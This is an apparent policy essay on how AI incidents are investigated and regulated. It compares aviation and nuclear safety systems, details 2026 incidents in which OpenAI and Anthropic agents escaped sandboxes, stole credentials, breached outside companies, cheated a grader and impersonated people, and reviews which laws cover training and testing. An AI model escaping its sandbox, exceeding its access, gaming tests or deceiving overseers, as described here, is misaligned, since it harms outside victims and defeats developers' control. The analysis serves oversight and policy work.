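The United crew's near miss led to a separate system for reporting events in which nobody is hurt. The FAA started it in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the system became known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

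Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. Analysts read them, sometimes call the sender for details, and then remove names and other identifying information. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart or a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The rest of the reports go into a public database. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation independently. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

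NASA now receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year. As with reports of AI incidents, the details are more useful than the total. Nobody can easily separate the reporting system's effect on safety from the effects of better engines, radar and training.

Learning from accidents has another limit. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article (2009), all catastrophic failures in a mature regulatory system are novel, because investigators have already taught everyone how to prevent the old ones. That is an exaggeration, since airlines sometimes repeat old mistakes, but it helps explain why near misses matter more as crashes become rarer.

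### When a crisis leads to learning

These examples are as selective as Love Canal and the *Eastland*, but they favour the opposite conclusion. *Policy Shock* (2017) is more systematic, with ten case studies of how governments responded to offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Their responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies.

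We still can't use the book to estimate how often an incident leads to a good rule. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain in the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow, to learn how it happened. They add that some crises change little, perhaps including mass shootings in the United States, and that some important reforms, such as the American acid rain program of 1990, did not need a crisis.

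*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists conditions that lead to significant rather than cosmetic change. They include severe harm, identifiable victims and villains, a persuasive story, a series of similar events, and reforms that the government had already tried to pass. Most of these were present at Love Canal too, so they may help explain how large a change will be, but not whether it will be well placed.

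Balleisen's questions for policymakers are more useful for that. He asks whether investigators have independence, authority and resources, and whether anyone checks what happens to their recommendations. He also asks whether policymakers have considered every available remedy, including the new risks each might create, as lifeboats did for the *Eastland*. He recommends planning for later revision and notes that the whole process often takes a decade or more.

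The editors favour permanent investigative agencies over commissions that governments appoint after each disaster. According to Bass Connections' *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation (2014-2015)*, the editors' students interviewed officials at the NTSB and at the CSB, which investigated the Texas City explosion. Both agencies are independent, but the CSB has struggled. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, quotes a complaint from a congressional hearing that the CSB's chairman had driven away all its experienced investigators. She concludes that independence is necessary but not enough, and that leadership and relationships with industry and regulators also matter.

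Three Mile Island is a partial exception to the case for permanent agencies, since Kemeny's commission was temporary. That may have been an advantage, because its investigation had to include the NRC, the permanent agency responsible for reactors. But the commission could not make the NRC carry out its recommendations. *Commission Recommendations* therefore called for a separate oversight committee to report to the president and Congress at least once a year.

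### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Experts who hoped a "Three Mile Island for AI" would lead to regulation may have underestimated how much the response to the original accident depended on existing institutions. Every American reactor needed a federal licence, and the NRC could order changes without a new law. The Public Health Service similarly controlled the release of every vaccine lot. In both cases, investigators could give their findings to an agency that already had the power to act on them.

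AI investigations are less independent. The fullest public account of the Hugging Face breach is OpenAI's own, although outsiders examined parts of the case. A government could address this by creating an AI agency or by giving the job to a general investigator. The Netherlands has had a general investigator since 2005. The Institute for Government's *The Dutch Safety Board* describes how the board investigates threats to public safety in many sectors and puts learning ahead of blame.

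Investigators could have better evidence about AI incidents than about air crashes, because a developer that has kept a model's weights and the original test environment can rerun the test thousands of times, changing one safeguard at a time. OpenAI did something similar when it measured how much its missing safeguards mattered. But a model may behave differently if it recognises the reconstruction, and investigators also need the original logs, which a company may delete or an agent may alter. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, so crash investigators don't depend on an airline's goodwill for such records.

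Copying aviation's near-miss system would also be hard. NASA can protect a pilot by removing the name and flight number, because thousands of other pilots could have written the same report. If only three companies train a certain kind of model, and a dozen employees saw one model escape from its sandbox, the description alone may identify the company and perhaps the person.

Speed seems to be the greatest difficulty. A reactor runs for decades, so a lesson that took six months to learn and five years to apply could still protect people for a long time. But suppose investigators spend six months on an AI incident and an agency takes another year to write the rule. A developer that releases a new model every four months will have released four more by then, and a rule about the first model's specific behavior may be useless.

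Some things change more slowly. The Kemeny Commission's most important findings concerned training, procedures, ignored warnings and the regulator's assumptions, all of which would have outlasted any particular valve. OpenAI's failure to act on the warning signs of May 2026 was the same kind of problem. A rule on who must receive such a warning, and who must decide whether testing continues, could also apply to the next model. A rule on training methods might not last as long, but it would probably outlast a ban on a single exploit.

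The Cutter case also shows that a government can act in weeks. But in 1955 the Public Health Service had its own laboratory, two years of experience testing the vaccine and the power to hold back each lot. AI regulators have had much less to work with. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, contrasts the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with Amazon's $4 billion investment in one company, Anthropic. If legislators want rules that an agency can revise every few months, they will also have to pay for people who can tell when a revision is needed.

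## Where the AI incidents of 2026 began and where they surfaced

The causes of the Hugging Face breach can be traced through OpenAI's documents, much as the Kemeny Commission looked beyond a stuck valve to explain the Three Mile Island accident. The breach surfaced during internal testing in July 2026, but the behaviour behind it had appeared in training two months earlier, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop it. Over the following months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and others disclosed more incidents. Most of these also surfaced in testing, although their causes differ.

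### May: the first signs in training

OpenAI's technical report describes a training run on May 8 in which an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents stored online. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had accidentally set it an impossible task. After a long attempt at the task, the agent tried to break into an internal service that many sandboxes shared. It failed but left a file behind.

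On May 12 another agent needed a missing database file and left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26 agents had escaped their isolation and reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened.

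The behaviour had already involved an outside company almost two months before the breach. On May 13, an agent in the same training experiment used another person's publicly exposed access token to search Hugging Face for the missing file. This agent did have permission to use the internet, and its search did no known damage.

### June and July: warnings and intrusion in testing

In June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On June 26 agents taking the test gained administrator control of the shared service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who investigated traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.

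The agents kept their access for another week, until their activity crashed the service late on July 4. Responders then found the intrusion, took the service offline and blocked the route the agents had used. They also rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. Testing resumed on July 7. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw, and they soon had a new message board.

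The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It had been in training during the weeks the first message board existed. Rebuilding the service removed the notes but did not change the model's weights.

The agents then looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. On July 9 one of them broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. On July 10 another found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, and on July 11 agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

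Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself by cutting off the agents' access on July 13, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned a different attack, in which the agents had turned to the company's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

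If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, this alert would not have gone off. OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### The causes behind the sandbox failure

The sandbox was the control that visibly failed, but OpenAI also reported causes in how it trained the models, which tests it monitored, how staff handled warnings and which tasks it set.

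In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which strengthened the behaviour. Such probing became more common during one of the main model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious messages, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. That caution is reasonable, since nobody has trained the same model without those rewards to see whether it would have behaved better.

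The reasoning monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere did not cover these tests. This gap is perhaps the simplest cause to fix, because the monitors already existed.

Escalation failed in two ways. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May", but only one team knew then, not the leaders who handled the July outage. A rule on who must be told about such a discovery might have helped. The June 27 warning did reach people who could advise on stopping the test, but they judged that it could continue even though they knew about the message board. To correct that judgement, they would have needed a rule on which findings require a pause, as well as a reporting rule.

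The tasks were also a problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Since the other 700 tasks accounted for only 7%, the two groups can be compared directly:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. Time may be part of the reason, since OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, although the test's creators believe that some of its tasks are.

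Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have reduced the pressure to cheat, but many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days even after they had obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

Agents also influenced one another. One noted in its reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline on a shared board. Others read the same board and refused to take part. A developer that tested only a single agent could have missed this influence.

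Several of these conditions count as root causes. A stronger sandbox would have prevented the breach, as would stopping the tests on June 27. A monitor might also have prevented it if staff had acted on its alert. A law requiring stronger sandboxes would therefore address one of these root causes.

OpenAI's repair in early July shows what can go wrong when people fix only the visible failure. The company closed the route it had found, restarted the tests with the same models and lost control again within about a day. But that repair was a quick patch to one service, whereas the redesign after the breach has several independent layers of isolation. A thorough repair of the sandbox might have worked even with the models unchanged.

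METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026), so the account of the training runs and of the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

### What the hundredfold drop can show

OpenAI estimates that its commercial setup can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold compared with the lighter instructions it normally uses when testing research models. If a model attacked infrastructure in 20 of every 100 runs under the test setup, for example, a hundredfold drop would bring this down to one run in 500.

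The comparison changes what surrounds a model but not the model itself, which suggests that a description of the model alone, such as its size or test score, will miss much of the risk.

However, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can" drop this far, so the typical effect may be smaller. The experiments also measured how often a model strays from its task by itself, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a customer deliberately asks for an attack. The number of attempted attacks could also rise even if the rate falls. If customers ran 1,000 times as many tasks of this kind as the laboratory did, a rate 100 times lower would still produce ten times as many attempts.

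OpenAI switched off its classifiers because they would have flagged the test itself as dangerous. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning does not have to block anything until the model leaves its sandbox. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model uses tools in training or testing and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the breach.

### Anthropic's four cybersecurity tests

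OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations in six runs, across three incidents. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and published the results on July 30.

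In the tests, which the security company Irregular had built, these models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox to use it.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

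Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while preparing records for an outside review by METR. It had happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records, including many from training, and found no other incident as severe.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the recorded run and given it progressively clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model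 interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness.

A legislator relying on the July account might have written a rule about network settings. That rule would have been useful, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. But it would not have changed the models' behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the figures may not apply to real systems.

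Anthropic looked in its training for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no definite one. The behaviour appeared in training records but did not become more common during training, whereas the probing at OpenAI did. The evidence that training makes such behaviour more common therefore comes only from OpenAI.

The two investigations also reached different findings about monitoring. OpenAI found that its reasoning monitors would have caught its breach early. Some of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Others, which can block an action as it happens, caught it reliably. Either kind could satisfy a rule that required "monitoring" without specifying how well it must work.

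The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four cases as a problem in the test supply chain, because one contractor had built all the tests. The contractor's setup explains the open connection, but the models responded differently once they were online, so the models themselves also mattered.

### Visa forms, a false tip and other tests

In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed visa applications on the department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not hacked the department's systems. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

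*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) says that the visa applications happened after the practice environments failed to load. The model apparently used the real website instead. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the pattern by reviewing transcripts and has since restricted live internet access during tests.

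Nineteen of the 20 applications came after Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and published its first three cases. A search for break-ins during cybersecurity tests did not prevent trouble in a test unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. This case therefore involved no failed isolation. The AI Incident Database records that OpenAI's agents were also involved. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), agents in this case created false human identities and used them to manipulate people.

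Something similar happened in October during a Trajectory Labs test of whether models behave as intended. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in which agents from the test probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests before release, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. At least four developers have now had incidents, so carelessness at one company is not enough to explain them.

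### Traces that outsiders found

Some agent activity became known without a developer reporting it. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, examined the public records of a web security service that agents had used to get around limits on their internet access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports evidence of agent activity dating back to at least March 6, 2026, and three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. The paper links at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents.

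A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed attempts, against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. The paper found no case in which agents had obtained information that was not already public.

Moody also describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. Other researchers date this to May and June, the same weeks as the message board inside OpenAI. The wiki incident became public only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known about it for months.

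These findings could mean that the incidents began in March or earlier, not in May. But people outside a company can usually see only the requests that reached a website, so they cannot tell whether the model that sent them was in training, in a test or doing work for an employee.

### What the pattern shows

The table lists the incidents by stage. A dash marks something that the accounts above do not establish.

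| Incident | Stage where harm surfaced | Stage where causes arose | Control that visibly failed | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Internal testing | Training and internal testing | Sandbox | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI then traced it to its models |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity-test incidents | Internal testing | Internal testing, in a contractor's setup; no definite cause found in training | Isolation from the internet | Anthropic, in old test records |
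| Anthropic's 20 visa applications | Internal testing | Internal testing, when practice environments failed to load | Limits on live web use | Anthropic, in old test records |
| UK AI Security Institute case | Testing by a government body | — | None; internet access was deliberate | The institute |
| Trajectory Labs test | Testing by an outside company | — | — | Reported by Epoch AI |
| Meta and Google cases | Internal testing | — | — | — |
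| Probing of public websites | — | — | — | Outside researchers |

In the cases with a detailed account, the visible failure was only part of the cause, because many of the models were also stuck. The OpenAI agents lacked files in May and faced unsolved tasks in July. Two of Anthropic's models could not reach their fictional targets, a third broke into outside systems after it could not abandon its task, and the visa model's practice sites had not loaded. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which addresses this problem directly. But many other models must have met broken tasks without attacking anyone, and nobody has published a comparison of the two groups.

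The table also partly supports rules about isolation. Better isolation would probably have prevented both the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four incidents, which did the most serious known damage. It would not have prevented the British case, where the testers wanted the model to have internet access. Tests like that need limits on what the model does online.

The table cannot show that most of the risk lies in testing. Companies searched their test records because a test had caused the Hugging Face breach, so that incident influenced where they found later ones. The rows are also not fully independent, because a single contractor built all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched 481 million records, going well beyond cybersecurity tests, and found nothing worse, which is some evidence that the concentration in testing is real. But the first stage of that search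 looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed harm inside the company.

The known cases are also a tiny part of what companies are examining. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes by late September. Most may be trivial. In Anthropic's first search, only six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar tests would produce about 43 break-ins, but the rate applies only to tests with safeguards off and a possible route to the internet.

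No row in the table covers internal deployment. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that incidents there can stay hidden. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. According to a follow-up letter from his office, the company did not answer.

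## Which stages the AI laws in force reach

Casar was asking about a stage that companies can largely keep private. Four laws, which start at different times, mainly determine whether companies must tell a government about an unreleased model. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, although some of its duties start only in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

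The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2, 2025. Enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU could not yet enforce these rules, and SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force.

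### Why many duties start at release

The use of release as a trigger in AI laws comes from product safety law. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes that model as one in which a company builds a product, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. The model makes sense if most of the harm happens after release, as it does with many products. For example, a faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on a public road.

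Release is also convenient for regulators because customers and journalists notice it, it has a specific date, and a company can hardly deny it. A rule that covered every experiment would be harder to enforce and could burden harmless research, a drawback that Kwon and Casper acknowledge.

Korzekwa gave two reasons why the model fits advanced AI poorly. First, tests cannot yet establish how an AI system will behave after release. He cited a researcher who tried to remove the fastest replicators among simulated organisms, but failed because they evolved to stop replicating whenever he tested them. This limit of testing is a problem for any rule that relies on tests, including one that applies before release. Second, an AI system, unlike a brake line, can harm outsiders while its developer is still building or testing it, as the Hugging Face breach showed three years later. Korzekwa still thought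 product rules might work well in combination with others.

In some industries, regulators step in before a product is released. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear inspectors work inside the plants, and that drug companies must give the FDA their trial plans before testing a drug on people, which Congress began to require after thalidomide. Rules triggered by release may also make safety work worse. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and similar organisations have argued that such rules encourage companies to rush their assessments as the release date approaches, and that regular reports would avoid this.

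### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". In the text of SB 53 held by AGORA, it covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
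4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

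OpenAI's models did two of these things in July when they evaded the company's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. But the breach injured no one and did limited financial damage, which rules out the first three kinds of event. Arnold and Llerena therefore tested it against each condition of the fourth. They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its investigation.

**Deception.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the company. But they may simply have used every available means, and in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August findings support the case for deception a little, because many agents kept up the attack in case the grader checked how they had found the answer. A lawyer could argue that they wanted to pass off a stolen answer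 as their own work, though another could reply that exploiting a software flaw is a break-in rather than a deception.

**Evaluation.** OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to see whether models would deceive it or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition. SB 53's exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of event, and only to tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, is therefore too broad in claiming that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If a developer lost control of a model during a safety test and someone died, it would have to report the death.

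Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. A model that is better at hacking could do more damage, but the same is true of most improvements in AI, and this breach did not come close to causing mass casualties. The August findings about the models' training, and about the agents' administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, strengthen the case that the condition was met. But the law gives no baseline for a "materially increased" risk, so a company could reasonably argue either way.

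All three conditions must hold for an incident to be reportable. Suppose a lawyer puts the chances that a court would accept each one at 60%, 80% and 40%. If the three are independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 19%, even though the lawyer thinks two of the conditions probably hold. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company may have to investigate before it knows whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased, when reporting is meant to produce that information.

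### What California's officials said

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The only California official it quoted on the law itself was Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it. Wiener said he still thought the law was strong and that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill the governor would sign, but that the work was not done. He did not say in those remarks whether the breach was reportable.

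Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", and KQED says lawmakers softened it to overcome industry resistance. They may therefore have defined an incident narrowly more to get the bill passed than because they misjudged where harm would occur. They also wrote the definition before the breach, so it is not an example of a rule that followed the last incident too closely.

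A report to California would have added little to what OpenAI published. The state's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary without company names. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its models were responsible and said so publicly the next day. SB 53 would have given it 15 days from discovery, until August 4.

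### What SB 53 requires before release

SB 53 applies to unreleased models as well as released ones. Among its main duties, only the public report on each new model depends on release. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duty to report critical safety incidents has no exception for unreleased models. The law may not cover a model that is still being trained, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing.

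Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company:

- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that circumvents oversight;
- reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company;
- protects the weights of unreleased models.

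These companies must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must give employees who work on such risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and Kwon and Casper note that the company must update those employees monthly on its investigation.

The law thus covers internal deployment, but how much it requires there depends largely on the framework each company writes for itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to make fewer or less rigorous ones.

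SB 53's coverage of internal testing is less clear, because the law does not define "internal use". If the term includes tests, OpenAI's framework had to cover the risk that models would circumvent oversight during the July evaluation. If it means only use for the company's own work, the specific duties on internal use do not cover the stage at which the breach happened. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, which slightly favours the narrower reading. Even on that reading, the framework has to explain how the company reduces catastrophic risk in general, which by the same definition includes risk from development.

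### What New York and Illinois add

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as one template with local additions. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the act, which covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

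Illinois also allows 72 hours. Under the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that the state senate passed, the period starts when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This partly answers the objection about long investigations, since a company cannot wait until it is certain. But it must still have reason to believe that the incident meets the whole definition. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, lists this reporting duty among those that start in January 2027.

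The main addition is an annual audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. An independent auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the company, and must be paid the same whatever it finds. The audit also covers internal use, because the framework does.

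If OpenAI had committed in its framework to monitoring the reasoning of models under test, an auditor might have found one cause of the breach, which was that the monitors did not cover those tests. Without that commitment, OpenAI could have passed the audit.

### The EU AI Act

The reach of the EU AI Act depends on two phrases. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, and "putting into service" includes a company's own use of an AI system. Kwon and Casper explain that the article on the Act's scope uses only the first phrase for general-purpose models, which seems to leave out a model that never goes on sale. But Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that a model should count as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies usually connect internal models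 to tools and other software, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models in operational use.

Testing is harder to bring under the Act. Another paragraph of the same article excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model is put on the market or into service. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

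A code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets out how companies can comply. It applies throughout a model's lifecycle, including development, but only to models that the Act covers. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses appear three times in the code and nowhere in the Act. Under the code, a near miss can require a company to reassess its whole safety framework. The most detailed document, a report on the model's capabilities and test results, is due only when the model goes on the market.

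The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, lists the harms that make an incident serious:

- death or serious damage to health;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
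- serious damage to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach fits this list poorly, but Kwon and Casper note that reporting under the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits it much better.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Under the Act's rules on scope, the reporting duty can depend on whether a model is on the EU market. OpenAI described only one of the two named models as pre-release. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, the duty clearly applied to it. A breach by unreleased models alone during a test might fall under the testing exemption, even if it did the same damage.

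OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, according to Herbosch. It also filed a serious incident report about the German-language wiki that its agents had taken over, although Hennis doubts that it met the Act's definition. The code says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may have made filing easier. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law does not make clear how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

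Since August, the AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines without waiting for a report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Constantin, citing Euronews, says that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, partly about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

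By November the Commission was also asking how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the companies answer fully, the EU will learn more about testing than any of the state laws would require them to disclose. If they cite the exemption and refuse, a court may have to decide how far it extends.

### The duties by stage

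In this table, "prevention" means a duty to reduce risk. Under the state laws, that duty is mostly to follow a plan the company wrote. Duties that depend on a framework apply only to large developers.

| Law | Training | Internal testing | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Prevention: protect unreleased weights. Reporting: critical safety incidents, with doubt about half-trained models | Prevention: assess dangerous capabilities. Reporting: critical safety incidents | Prevention: manage risk from internal use. Reporting: regular risk summaries and critical safety incidents | Prevention: review safeguards before release. Reporting: public report on each model and critical safety incidents |
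| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As California, plus reporting: registration | As California | As California | As California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | As California, plus audit | As California, plus audit | As California, plus audit | As California, plus audit |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026) | Prevention and reporting: disputed if the model is not yet on the market | Prevention and reporting: disputed if the model is not yet on the market | Prevention: assess and reduce risk, if the model is part of a system in service. Reporting: serious incidents | Prevention: assess and reduce risk. Reporting: detailed model report and serious incidents |

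### Which of Kwon and Casper's gaps remain

Kwon and Casper reviewed the rules that governments had passed or proposed in 2025 and found three gaps in how those rules treat internal deployment. All three remain, though the last has narrowed.

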